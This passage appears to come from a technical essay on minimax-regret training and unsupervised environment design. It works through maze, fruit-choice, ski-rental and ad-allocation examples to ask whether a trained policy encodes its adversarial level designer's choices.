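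The argument excludes only the agent model, the most demanding of the four meanings of "encode". Both designers favour levels where the policy does badly, so a policy could encode a selection rule that is accurate for either. Both also produce some mix of levels, whose frequencies a policy could store. Showing that a policy needs neither the rule nor the frequencies requires a case like the zero-regret one, where neither would improve its actions.

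As the first section noted, the guarantee weakens when the policy also trains on random levels. An example from Jiang and colleagues shows how. In the version here, the maximum score is 100 and half of the training levels are random. There are two special levels, 1 and 2, and many ordinary ones, say a hundred.

| Policy | Special level 1 | Special level 2 | Each ordinary level |
|---|---|---|---|
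| Specialist A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Generalist A | 52 | 0 | 26 |
| Generalist B | 0 | 52 | 26 |

A policy that chooses a specialist by coin flip has a regret of 50 on each special level and 26 on the ordinary ones, and no policy has a lower maximum regret. If all training levels come from a regret-seeking designer that alternates between the special levels, a specialist scores 50 on average and a generalist 26, so training favours the specialists. If half the levels are random instead, a specialist scores about 25.5 on average and a generalist 26, so training favours choosing a generalist by coin flip. That policy scores 26 on every level, and the random levels have therefore raised the worst-case regret, which occurs on the special levels, from 50 to 74.

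Random levels cannot harm the equilibrium policy if some policy has zero regret on every level. That policy would have zero regret on the combined mix, so any best response to the mix must also have zero regret on every level in it. The mix includes the levels that the regret-seeking designer chose because the equilibrium policy's regret is highest there, so that policy has no regret on any level. Random levels can therefore do harm only when different levels require conflicting behaviour, as the two special levels do.

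### Low regret from an accurate world model

A policy can also reach low regret by predicting what its actions will do. In *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023) study agents that first explore without reward and learn a *world model*. This network compresses past observations into an internal state and predicts how that state will change after each action. Once the researchers specify a reward, they train a policy on experience that the world model generates.

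Fix an environment and a reward. Let $V$ be a policy's true return and $\hat V$ the return that the model predicts. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that is really best and $\hat\pi$ the one that is best according to the model. The regret of $\hat\pi$ splits into three parts:

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\big[V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

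The middle part is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ is best according to the model. The other two are errors in the model's predictions. Rigter and colleagues bound both errors and obtain, for any reward between 0 and 1 per step,

$$\max_\theta R(\hat\pi_\theta,\theta)\;\le\;\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_\theta e(\theta).$$

Here $e(\theta)$ is the model's average error in environment $\theta$ along the path of an explorer that seeks out the model's mistakes. The error at each step is the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and at most 1. A model that is accurate in every environment therefore yields low regret in every environment. Such a model has to describe how the environments work, but not why anyone chose them.

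The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. With $\gamma=0.99$ it multiplies the error by 39,600, while returns cannot exceed 100, so it is uninformative unless the average error is below about 0.0025. It also depends on two strong assumptions, that training inside the model finds the best policy for each environment and that the internal state captures everything relevant in the history, including which environment the agent is in. If a maze hides what is around the next corner, a good prediction must use how often each possibility came up in training, and a stored prior could enter the model that way.

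Given the bound, a designer could look for errors in the model instead of regret. WAKER, the designer built by Rigter and colleagues, trains several prediction networks, uses their disagreement to estimate the error in each environment, and collects more data where the estimate is high. It still picks a fifth of the environments at random. The researchers could not compute regret in their tests, so they ran each policy in 100 random environments and averaged the ten worst results.

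In a task where the agent sorts coloured blocks, this worst-case score was 0.71 with WAKER and 0.40 with random environments. With a simulated car in place of the simpler agent, the scores were 0.89 and 0.67. WAKER did better on almost all tasks. Always training in the most complex environment gave only 0.24 and 0.04 on the same two tasks. WAKER never calculates regret while it collects data, so a designer can produce a policy that holds up in bad cases without selecting for the policy's weaknesses.

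### When the goal is out of sight

Most of the mazes above do not satisfy the zero-regret assumption. The best policy for a particular maze heads straight for the goal, whereas the agent has to search for it. Suppose a corridor ends in a junction with two arms, each ten steps long, and the goal is out of sight at the end of one of them. Trying the wrong arm first adds 20 steps. With the PAIRED reward and a limit of 250 steps, that is a regret of $0.9\times20/250=0.072$ (ignoring discounting), and no policy can avoid it for both positions of the goal. If the designer usually put the goal on the right in training, the agent may learn to look there first, and its search order then reflects the designer's habits.

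One reply is that the order of search often matters much less than the ability to search. An agent that never finds a goal 20 steps away has a regret of about 0.93, some 13 times the regret from the wrong turn. The order would not matter at all if reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 at any time before a generous limit. Every search that covers the whole maze would then have zero regret, and the zero-regret argument would apply even though the goal is hidden.

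This reply gets weaker as mazes grow or time limits tighten. When the agent doesn't have time to look everywhere, its search order determines whether it succeeds, and a good order hedges between levels that look the same. The wall-following agents have a similar weakness. An agent that always follows the right-hand wall may take a long route to a goal just to its left, so a regret-seeking designer has a specific reason to put goals there.

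Unavoidable regret also weakens the case for competence. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) points out that once the agent's regret is within the minimax bound on all levels, the designer offers only levels where regret cannot fall any further, so learning stagnates even if the agent could still improve on other levels.

Suppose that some of the training doors are closed and others are glass, so that the prize is visible. Closed doors have an unavoidable regret of 3/4. A policy can therefore open the wrong glass door a quarter of the time when the prize is on the left and still be a minimax-regret policy, because its regret there is $3\times1/4=3/4$. Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective that selects a subset of the minimax-regret policies. In their experiments, an algorithm for this objective kept learning after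 ordinary regret-based training had stalled. The problem does not arise when one policy can achieve zero regret on every level, because every minimax-regret policy must then do the same.

### Traces of the levels met most often

Even an agent that sees everything may keep habits from the levels most common in its training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with a simulated mouse that sees its whole maze and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In most training levels the cheese was in the top left corner, so going to the corner worked nearly as well as going to the cheese. The researchers varied the share of training levels with the cheese elsewhere from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents on levels where the cheese was not in the corner.

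Agents trained on random levels kept going to the corner until informative levels made up about 10% of training. This can happen when training for average return, because if informative levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return can have a regret as large as $\varepsilon/\alpha$ on them. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.001$, this allows a regret of 10, which is more than the whole return at stake, so the policy can ignore the cheese. But a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, however rare.

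The regret-based methods did better, and all of them avoided the habit when the share of informative levels was 1%. ACCEL, with exact regret calculated by a route-finding program, avoided it at every share above zero that the researchers tried. In those tests, ACCEL's edits could not turn an uninformative level into an informative one. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL avoided the habit even when none of the original levels were informative. The weaker methods failed when informative levels became rare enough. In a harder task with keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random levels because the estimates were misleading.

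Training frequencies can therefore affect a policy. However, a policy acting on a stored prior would not run to the corner when the cheese is in plain view elsewhere, because clear evidence would outweigh the prior. The habit of running to the corner also causes regret, so a designer that finds high-regret levels will train against it. To the extent that the habit survives, training has fallen short of a minimax-regret policy.

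A network may also be too small to reach zero regret on every level. The designer then again has particular levels to prefer, and which levels the network handles well depends on the designer's choices, although the network need not represent those choices. Even a large enough network can keep harmless habits. If two routes to the cheese are equally short, a preference for either has zero regret, so a regret-seeking designer has no reason to train it away.

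## When levels cannot be told apart

The zero-regret argument fails when two levels look the same to the agent but require different actions. Beukman and colleagues illustrate this with two T-mazes, each a corridor that ends in a junction. The goal is in the left arm of one maze and the right arm of the other, and nothing the agent sees before it turns shows which maze it is in. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for taking the wrong arm.

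A policy that turns left with probability $p$ has a regret of $2(1-p)$ when the goal is on the left and $2p$ when it is on the right. These add up to 2, so the larger is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when $p = 1/2$. This minimum is called *irreducible regret*. Each maze alone has a policy with no regret, but no policy has a regret below 1 on both.

The designer in this example can also build ordinary mazes, where regret is at most 0.9. At equilibrium it therefore builds only the T-mazes, so learning on ordinary mazes can stall. It builds each T-maze half the time, because with a 60–40 split the agent could always turn towards the more common side and lower its average regret to 0.8.

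Another task in the same paper has 64 levers, one of which is correct. When the agent cannot see which, the correct lever earns 10 and any other loses 10, so pulling one at random has an expected regret of about 19.7. Agents trained by regret-based replay found the hidden lever about once in 64 tries, roughly the same rate as random guessing. But an agent that always pulled the same lever would also succeed that often if the test levels favoured no lever, and its largest regret would be 20, only slightly higher than for random pulling. The success rate is therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned to hedge.

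### Apple or banana

How often a level comes up can affect the best action only while the agent is unsure which level it is on. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show this by writing the value of a policy after a history $h$ as a weighted sum over levels:

$$V(\pi\mid h)\;\propto\;\sum_{\theta}\Lambda(\theta)\,P(h\mid\theta)\,V(\pi\mid h,\theta).$$

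If only one level could have produced $h$, the sum has a single term, and the designer's probability $\Lambda(\theta)$ scales the value of every policy equally. Changing that probability does not change the best action, as long as it stays above zero. When several levels could have produced $h$, how often the designer chooses each one relative to the others can affect the best action.

The T-mazes are too symmetric to show how they matter, because the policy's odds and the designer's odds are both one half. A task from Jiang and colleagues has unequal stakes. The agent makes its way through up to eight rooms, and in the last one it eats either an apple or a banana. Only one of the fruits is right, and the agent cannot see which. The right apple earns 3, the right banana earns 10, and the wrong fruit earns nothing. Leaving the rooms aside, the regrets are:

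| | Apple is right | Banana is right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent eats the apple | 0 | 10 |
| Agent eats the banana | 3 | 0 |

Suppose the policy eats the apple with probability $p$. Its regret is $3(1-p)$ if the apple is right and $10p$ if the banana is. The first falls as $p$ rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

$$3(1-p)=10p\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\tfrac{3}{13}\approx0.23.$$

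The regret is then $30/13\approx2.31$, whichever fruit is right.

Now suppose the designer makes the apple right with probability $q$. Eating the apple has an average regret of $10(1-q)$, and eating the banana has one of $3q$. The agent will take whichever is smaller, so the designer gets the most regret where the two are equal:

$$10(1-q)=3q\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=\tfrac{10}{13}\approx0.77.$$

This again gives 30/13. Neither side can gain by changing alone, so the two mixes form an equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues give the same figure of 10/13 as the point where the better choice switches from the banana to the apple. (When they trained agents by regret-based replay, the right fruit kept switching during training.)

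The policy's odds are the reverse of the designer's. Eating the apple is right on 77% of the designer's levels, yet the policy eats it 23% of the time. The two closed doors discussed earlier have the same structure. In general, if a wrong choice has regret $a$ on one level and $b$ on the other, the policy takes the action suited to the first level with probability $a/(a+b)$. The designer picks that level with probability $b/(a+b)$, and the expected regret is $ab/(a+b)$.

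### The least favourable distribution

For any mix of levels, one can ask how low an average regret a policy could reach if it knew the mix. A *least favourable distribution* is a mix that makes this figure as high as possible. With the fruit, the figure is

$$\min\{10(1-q),\;3q\},$$

which rises steadily from zero, peaks at $q=10/13$ and falls back to zero. The designer gains nothing from making one fruit right every time, because an agent that knew this would simply eat that fruit. It gains most where knowing the mix gives the agent no reason to prefer either fruit. Because the banana is worth so much more, the apple has to be right much more often to reach that point.

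The *minimax theorem*, which John von Neumann proved for finite games, guarantees that this works in general. If both sides may randomise, then

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}R(\pi,\Lambda)=\max_{\Lambda}\min_{\pi}R(\pi,\Lambda).$$

On the left, the policy commits first and the designer responds with the levels that are worst for it. On the right, the designer commits first to a mix of levels, and the policy responds knowing that mix. By the theorem, the regret is the same in either order.

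Randomising is essential here. *Learning Minimax Estimators via Online Learning* (2020) points out that in typical statistical problems the right-hand side would be zero if the opponent had to announce a single state of the world. It would also be zero if the opponent had to announce the fruit. The paper also gives a converse: when the two sides of the equation are equal, any minimax rule and any least favourable distribution together form an equilibrium, so one can find the rule and the distribution separately, without simulating a contest between them.

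### What the policy's odds record

The figures for several policies show why we cannot explain the 3/13 by saying that the policy expects the designer's mix and acts accordingly.

| Chance of eating the apple | Regret if apple is right | Regret if banana is right | Average on the designer's mix | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 2.31 | 3.00 |
| 3/13 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
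| 1/2 | 1.50 | 5.00 | 2.31 | 5.00 |
| 10/13 | 0.69 | 7.69 | 2.31 | 7.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 10.00 | 2.31 | 10.00 |

Every policy does equally well against the designer's mix, so an agent that knew the mix exactly would have no reason to eat the apple with probability 3/13 rather than any other. If it copied the designer's frequencies into its own behaviour, its largest regret would be 7.69. A slightly wrong estimate would not lead it to 3/13 either, because it would always eat the banana if it put the chance of the apple being right at 0.76, and always eat the apple if it put that chance at 0.78.

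The designer does equally well making either fruit the right one only when the policy eats the apple with probability 3/13. If the policy ate the apple more often, the designer would do best to make the banana right every time, and if it ate the apple less often, to make the apple right every time. The designer's odds likewise leave the policy indifferent between the two fruits, and both sides' odds follow from the prizes, 3 and 10.

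Zuzic, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Algorithms for Online Allocation Problems Using Adversarial Training*, make the same point with rock–paper–scissors. Always playing rock is a best reply to an opponent who plays the three moves equally often, but it loses to anyone who notices. They conclude that training an algorithm on the worst-case mix of inputs is not enough to recover the best algorithm.

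The mix of levels doesn't determine the policy, because designers with different aims can produce the same mix. Suppose a hostile designer tries to minimize the agent's return instead of maximizing its regret. If the policy eats the apple with probability $p$, its expected return is $3p$ when the apple is right and $10(1-p)$ when the banana is. The smaller of these is largest at $p=10/13$. The hostile designer's best mix makes the apple right with probability 10/13, the same as the regret-maximizing designer's. Yet the equilibrium policy eats the apple 77% of the time with the hostile designer and 23% of the time with the regret-maximizing one.

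This comparison also gives the encoding claim its best support so far. Anyone who knew the prizes and the two possible aims could tell from the policy's odds which designer it had trained against. But learning these odds from average regret requires a designer that changes the levels when the policy changes. On any fixed mix other than 10/13, the best reply is to eat the same fruit every time. At exactly 10/13, all odds give the same average regret, so training doesn't favour 3/13.

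However, a developer could calculate 3/13 by hand and write it into a program that never interacts with a designer. A trained network could encode the same odds as a single number in its last layer, a log-odds of −1.20 for the apple. Like the biased coin at the closed doors, such a network would match the designer's mix in behaviour without a stored prior, selection rule or agent model.

It is more accurate to say that the policy encodes its own half of the game's solution than to say that it encodes the designer's choice. The number does encode that choice in the sense that an outsider who knows the game can work out one from the other, but the outsider could also work out the choice from the prizes alone.

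### Renting or buying skis

The second example has infinitely many levels. A skier doesn't know how long the season will last. She can rent skis at a fixed rate, or buy them once and pay nothing more. A level is a season length, and two seasons look identical until the shorter one ends. If the purchase price is 1 and time is measured by the rent it costs, renting through a season of length $x$ costs $x$. With hindsight, the lowest cost is then $x$ for seasons up to length 1, and 1 for anything longer.

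Computer scientists usually judge a buying rule by its *competitive ratio*, which is its expected cost divided by the lowest cost possible with hindsight, in the season where that ratio is largest. Buying as soon as the rent paid equals the price gives a competitive ratio of 2. No rule without randomness does better, but a rule that picks the buying time at random can.

Let $F(t)$ be the probability that the skier has bought by time $t$ if the season lasts that long, and $f(t)$ the corresponding density. The aim is an expected cost of $cx$ for every season up to length 1, with the constant $c$ as small as possible. Extending the season by a moment adds rent if she has not yet bought, and adds the purchase price if she buys just then. The expected cost therefore grows at the rate

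$$1-F(x)+f(x)=c.$$

Since $c$ is constant, differentiating gives $f'(x)=f(x)$, so $f$ is a multiple of $e^x$. The probabilities must add up to 1 by time 1, which fixes the multiple:

$$f(x)=\frac{e^{x}}{e-1},\qquad c=\frac{e}{e-1}\approx1.582.$$

She has certainly bought by time 1, so a season longer than that adds nothing to her cost or to the lowest possible cost. The ratio of the two is therefore the same for every season length, and an adversary choosing the length would be indifferent.

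Exponentially distributed season lengths with a mean of 1 make the skier indifferent in turn. If she plans to buy at time $t$, she pays an average of $1-e^{-t}$ in rent, and with probability $e^{-t}$ the season lasts long enough for her to pay the purchase price of 1. Her average total is 1 for every $t$, and also 1 if she never buys. If she knew the season's length in advance, she would pay $1-1/e$ on average. Every rule therefore averages $e/(e-1)$ times the hindsight cost, so no rule can have a lower ratio on every season. *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals* (2026) uses the same property in a variant with random signals. From a certain time on, its season lengths make the expected remaining rent equal to the purchase price, so all later purchase times have the same expected cost.

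The density $e^x/(e-1)$ depends on what the skier wants to achieve. As with the fruit, knowing how the seasons are distributed would not lead her to it. In *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental*, Dinitz, Im and colleagues (2023) point out that this density controls only the average. If the season ends when the rent has reached half the purchase price, she has about a 37% chance of paying more than twice the hindsight cost. They therefore look for the best rule that caps that chance. With a cap of 19%, she might buy in five separate periods, with no chance of buying between them. With a cap of 18%, there are six such periods. The possible seasons are the same in all these problems.

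The constant 1.582 is a ratio, whereas regret is a difference. Under the rule above, the regret is $0.582x$, so it grows with the season up to 0.582. A rule with the same regret for every season needs its expected cost to grow exactly as fast as $x$ does. This requires $f(x)=F(x)$, and so

$$F(x)=e^{x-1}.$$

She buys at once with probability $1/e$, or about 37%, and otherwise at a random time before 1. Her regret is $1/e$ on every season. Exponential seasons are the worst case for this measure too, because every rule has an average regret of $1-(1-1/e)=1/e$ on them. The same mix of levels therefore again goes with two different policies.

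A program could arrive at this second rule by explicitly using a forecast. *Online Algorithms via Minimax and Posterior Matching* (Kesselheim, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) studies a skier who knows the distribution of season lengths. At each moment, the probability that the skier has bought skis equals the probability that buying will prove right in hindsight, given that the season has lasted this long. With a suitable waiting period at the start, the rule's average cost is at most $e/(e-1)$ times the average cost of the best choice in hindsight, whatever the distribution. The minimax theorem then implies that some randomized rule achieves the same ratio without knowing the distribution.

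Suppose this skier expects exponential seasons with a mean of 1 and does not wait at the start. A season that has reached time $t$ will last until time 1 with probability $e^{-1}/e^{-t}=e^{t-1}$, so the matching rule gives exactly the minimax-regret policy. One program could store the exponential distribution, update it as the season goes on and match its buying to the result. Another could draw a random number on the first day and look up a purchase date in a table. The two programs would behave identically, although only the first stores a prior. Overwriting the stored distribution, the test described earlier, would distinguish them.

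Even in the first program, the forecast alone does not determine the policy. The skier is indifferent among all purchase times when season lengths are exponential, so the matching rule selects this policy from the many that would cost her the same.

### A network trained against a search

Zuzic and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn the ski rule without human examples. The network receives two numbers, a time and the price of the skis, each as a fraction of the longest possible season. It outputs the probability of having bought the skis by that time. The network has four layers of 256 units, whose output sets the weights of 50 fixed bell curves that sum to the distribution of buying times.

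The adversary was a search program with no network of its own. In each round, it picked a few prices at random, tried season lengths in steps of 0.01, and trained the network on the combination that gave the worst ratio. After a few minutes, the network's worst ratio was about 1.59, compared with a theoretical best of 1.582, and the learned buying curves were very close to the optimal ones.

It is hard to see where such a network could represent an adversary. Its inputs contain nothing about an adversary, earlier seasons or the search, so it could not detect if the search started favouring short seasons. A selection rule would also be of little use to it, because no input after training could indicate that its weaknesses, or the response to them, had changed.

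A stored prior is easier to imagine. The network has well over 100,000 adjustable weights, and some of its units could compute the chance that the season will last long enough to justify buying. But the optimal probability has a short formula in the two inputs, time $\tau$ and price $\beta$. It is $(e^{\tau/\beta}-1)/(e-1)$ until $\tau$ reaches $\beta$ and 1 afterwards. A network could approximate this curve directly, without a forecast. Zuzic and colleagues compared the output with the optimal curve but did not report what the units compute, so their result fits either possibility.

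The training procedure gives some reason to doubt that the network keeps a detailed record of the search's choices. Near the optimum, every season length is almost equally bad, so small errors in the learned curve decide which one the search picks next, and the next round of training changes those errors. Averaged over many rounds, the choices may still come close to a least favourable distribution. Classical results guarantee this for certain learning rules, but not for the ordinary gradient descent used to train the network.

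### Selling advertisements

The main experiments of Zuzic and colleagues concern a harder problem called AdWords, in which a seller assigns advertising slots to several advertisers with fixed budgets. The slots arrive one at a time, each with a bid from every advertiser, and the seller must assign each slot before seeing the next. A small case resembles the T-maze. Two advertisers have a budget of 1 each, and both bid 1 for the first slot, but only one will bid for the second. If the seller gives that advertiser the first slot, its budget is gone and the total revenue is 1 instead of 2. The seller cannot tell at the first slot which advertiser this is.

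When bids are small compared with budgets, the best guarantee is $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the hindsight revenue. A known rule achieves this by multiplying each bid by $1-e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the fraction of that advertiser's budget still unspent, and choosing the advertiser with the highest result. The rule favours high bids but keeps the remaining budgets roughly even, in case only one of the advertisers bids later.

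The learning seller is a network that scores each advertiser using six numbers: its bid, the unspent fraction of its budget, its total budget, and the sums of these over all advertisers. A second network builds hard sequences of 25 slots for five advertisers. The program repeatedly resets this second network to improve its chances of finding the worst sequence as the seller changes, and stores hard sequences for further training.

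The seller earned nearly as much revenue as the known rule on two standard families of hard inputs, neither of which was supplied in training. On one family, thick-z, it averaged 17.76 out of a possible 25, against 18.01 for the known rule and 15.9 for a greedy seller that always takes the highest bid. The network favoured the higher bidder when two advertisers had equal budgets left, and the one with more money left when their bids were equal.

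The network also worked on sequences much longer than any its adversary had built. With 400 slots and 20 advertisers, it earned 260 on thick-z inputs, compared with 277 for the known rule and 221 for the greedy seller. This suggests that the network learned a general way of balancing bids and budgets, although the wider gap to the known rule shows that the method did not carry over perfectly.

Zuzic and colleagues also trained a seller on a fixed mixture of the two hard families. It did well on both, but it captured a smaller share of the possible revenue on easy random sequences than on the harder sequences the adversary built later, possibly in part because the random sequences were unfamiliar. The result still agrees with the rock–paper–scissors argument, since training on a fixed set of hard inputs did not make the seller robust.

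Adversarial training lowers performance on ordinary inputs. The researchers generated the ordinary inputs with a power-law process meant to resemble real advertising, and set the budgets so that greedy selling would do well. The table gives the average share of the hindsight revenue with five advertisers.

| Seller | Hard inputs (thick-z) | Ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Known worst-case rule | 0.714 | 0.939 |
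| Greedy | 0.636 | 0.993 |
| Network, adversarial training only | 0.714 | 0.878 |
| Network, ordinary inputs in 90% of training steps | 0.708 | 0.984 |
| Network, ordinary inputs only | 0.622 | 0.989 |

The network trained only against the adversary loses more than a tenth of the possible revenue on ordinary inputs. A seller that expected an adversary to choose the next slot would lose revenue this way, but so would one with a fixed policy of saving budgets. The known rule also loses revenue on these inputs, even though its formula contains only bids and budgets. The network with mixed training does nearly as well as the best seller in each column, so a small share of adversarial inputs provides most of the protection.

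### Estimators learned against a prior

Statisticians have used similar training to find good estimation procedures. In *Adversarial Monte Carlo Meta-Learning of Optimal Prediction Procedures*, Luedtke, Chung and Sofrygin (2020) set up a game between two players, and training adjusts both. Nature chooses a prior over the possible sources of data, and the other player chooses a procedure, represented by a neural network, that turns a data set into predictions. The adversary is there to make the procedure work well whatever the true source is, and they say they do not assume that a malicious agent is contaminating the data.

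*Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (Qiu and Luedtke, 2020) limits the adversary to priors that agree with what the statistician already knows, for example that a quantity probably lies in a certain range. If only one prior is allowed, the procedure only has to be the best reply to it, and if every prior is allowed, the problem becomes the ordinary minimax one. The procedure can therefore depend heavily on prior knowledge, but that knowledge comes from the statistician who set the limits.

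These methods aim at the same kind of equilibrium but differ in whether priors go into building the procedure. The algorithm in *Learning Minimax Estimators via Online Learning* repeatedly computes the best estimator for a given prior, then returns a random choice among many such estimators, along with a least favourable prior. The designer's choices therefore enter the construction of each estimator, although the finished estimators need not contain the priors that produced them. Luedtke and colleagues instead adjust their network gradually and never have to compute the best procedure for any particular prior.

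The lesson of the fruit example also does not hold for every estimation problem. Suppose the task is to guess a hidden number that is either 0 or 10, and the penalty is the square of the error. The minimax guess is 5. The least favourable distribution gives each number a probability of one half, and 5 is the only best guess against that distribution. Expecting the designer's mix would therefore be enough to reach the minimax answer, which it was not with the apple and the banana.

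Unlike a guess, which can lie between the two possibilities, the agent's choice must be one fruit or the other, so the agent can compromise only by randomising. In a maze, if the equilibrium policy always takes a particular turn and every other turn would do worse on the designer's mix, expecting that mix can explain the turn in the same way. If the policy randomises between two turns, both do equally well on the mix, so the odds of taking each turn need another explanation.

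## Whether the policy believes what the designer would choose

The strongest case for the encoding claim comes from research on *meta-learning*, in which a system trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Combined with the definition of equilibrium, results from that field give the following argument, which is a reconstruction:

1. A policy with memory that trains on a distribution of tasks comes to act like a Bayesian who has that distribution as a prior.
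2. At the equilibrium of minimax-regret training, that distribution is the designer's worst-case mix of levels.
3. Therefore the policy's prior is what a worst-case designer would choose.

The argument only requires the policy to learn the statistics of its training, not to reason about the designer.

### How training on many tasks produces a Bayesian

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains the first premise with coins. Suppose a network watches ten tosses of a coin and must estimate the chance of heads before each one. Each episode of ten tosses uses a new coin, whose bias the program draws uniformly between 0 and 1 and never reveals. The program clears the network's memory between episodes.

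Coins biased towards heads are more likely than others to start with two heads. Among all the episodes that start this way, the third toss therefore comes up heads three times in four. A network that minimises its prediction error learns to answer 3/4 after two heads, which is also the answer that Bayes' rule gives. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the answer is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Nobody programs Bayes' rule into the network, which only has to match the frequencies that follow each history. For a task $\theta$, a history $h$ and a next observation $x$, those frequencies are

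$$P(x\mid h)=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid h)\,P(x\mid\theta,h),$$

where $P(\theta\mid h)$ is the updated probability of the task. The prior in that update is the distribution from which the program drew the tasks. Similar reasoning covers an agent that acts, because the best policy for the whole distribution has to treat each history as evidence about the current task.

For prediction the proof is very short, and Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, set it out. The network pays a penalty of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. Let $\xi(x)$ be the probability of a whole sequence $x$, averaged over tasks, and $\rho(x)$ the probability that some predictor gives it. The predictor's expected excess penalty is

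$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\left[\log\frac{\xi(x)}{\rho(x)}\right]\ge0,$$

with equality only if $\rho=\xi$. The Bayesian predictor is therefore the only one with the lowest expected penalty.

Real networks come close to this only if they can represent the Bayesian solution and training finds it. Genewein and colleagues also prove that a model without memory cannot in general learn to predict this way, because the updated probabilities depend on the history.

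### Comparing a network's memory with a Bayesian's

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the claim on 14 tasks with known exact solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, such as the coins. In the other four, the agent chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode lasted 20 steps. After training, the networks' predictions and winnings were almost indistinguishable from those of the exact Bayesian programs.

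The researchers then compared the internal states of a network and the Bayesian program. They fed both the same history and trained a small translator network to turn the state of one into that of the other. For a translation to count as good, the translated state had to be close to the real one, and the output calculated from it had to match the output of the original system.

Translation from the trained networks to the Bayesian programs passed both tests. In the other direction, the outputs did not always match, probably because the networks store distinctions that the task doesn't require. For a coin of fixed bias, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads carry the same information, so the Bayesian program has one state for both. A network may have two, and a translator can't produce two different states from the program's single state.

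A close match between the network's states and the Bayesian program's is poor evidence by itself, because Mikulik and colleagues often found one in untrained networks too. They suspect that a large random network gives almost every history its own state, so a translator can recover whatever the Bayesian program would have recorded. The match in outputs is therefore more informative.

Even a perfect translation would not locate a stored prior. The state of the Bayesian program is a record of evidence, such as one head and no tails. Given that record, someone who thinks all biases equally likely would put the chance of heads at 2/3, and someone who expects mostly lopsided coins might put it at 3/4. Both have the same counts, and they use their priors only when they turn those counts into a prediction. In a network, that step may be spread over many weights. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya,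 Delétang and colleagues (2022) likewise note that an agent trained this way might compute beliefs internally but in general need not.

There is better evidence that training frequencies persist in behaviour. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 coin tosses in which the coin's bias changed at hidden moments, following one of two random rules. They then tested the networks on changes that followed a different rule. Networks trained on one of the two rules did about as well as the exact Bayesian program for that rule, and those trained on the other did slightly better than the program for theirs, though neither program was right for the test. The networks had therefore kept using the old frequencies where they no longer held, much as a policy would if it applied its designer's frequencies to someone else's mazes.

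### Whose distribution the policy learns

At an exact equilibrium, the second premise is true by definition. Before training reaches one, the designer's mix of environments keeps changing, whereas Ortega and colleagues assume a fixed distribution of tasks and a fully minimised loss. They suggest extensions of the method that depart from these assumptions, such as changing the distribution according to the learner's performance to make the learner sensitive to risk, and training several agents together to find the equilibrium of a game.

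In the fruit task from the previous section, Jiang and colleagues found large swings in the share of training levels on which the apple was right. The better fruit changes each time that share crosses 10/13, so the fruit chosen by a network that follows its recent training will depend on when training stops. A network that averages over a longer period may learn a prior that the designer never used at any one time.

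The equilibrium also doesn't determine what the policy does on levels the designer never picks. A minimax-regret policy can make avoidable mistakes there, as in the mixture of closed and glass doors. Beukman and colleagues add that chance and the network's starting weights usually determine which minimax-regret policy training reaches. Giving the policy a prior equal to the designer's mix would not determine what it does there either, because Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the history, which is zero if no level in the mix could have produced it.

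### Many priors fit the same behaviour

Even if training settles and the policy is a best reply to the designer's mix, it may also be a best reply to many other mixes. For example, always eating the banana is best whenever the apple is right less than 10/13 of the time.

The size of the prizes adds another ambiguity. In the previous section's weighted sum over levels, the choice depends only on the product of each level's probability and the return there. An agent that is indifferent between the fruits could be giving the apple a 10/13 chance, with a prize of 3 for the apple and 10 for the other fruit, or giving each fruit a 1/2 chance, with equal prizes. An observer who knows the prizes are 3 and 10 can rule out the second interpretation. But a network trained on reward doesn't have to represent probability and return separately, because it can choose using a single value for each action.

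The argument works best for prediction, where each prior has only one best reply, as with the hidden number in the previous section. Genewein and colleagues use a well-known predictor that has both a prior and a worst-case guarantee, published by Krichevsky and Trofimov in 1981. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses it puts the chance of heads at

$$\frac{k+\tfrac12}{n+1}.$$

This is Bayes' rule with a prior that favours lopsided coins, and it gives the 3/4 after a single head mentioned above. The predictor has an optimal worst-case guarantee on regret for a coin of unknown bias, where regret is the excess penalty over someone who knew the bias. It comes from a formula, so it has no designer and needs no training. A prior can therefore suit the worst case without reflecting anyone's choices.

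### A refinement that covers the unused levels

The stricter objective of Beukman and colleagues, mentioned earlier, settles how to behave on levels the first designer ignores. It consists of a series of games:

1. Find an equilibrium of the ordinary minimax-regret game.
2. Set aside every level that the designer uses there, and fix what the policy does after any history it could meet on those levels.
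3. Find an equilibrium on the remaining levels, with the policy free to change only what it does after other histories.
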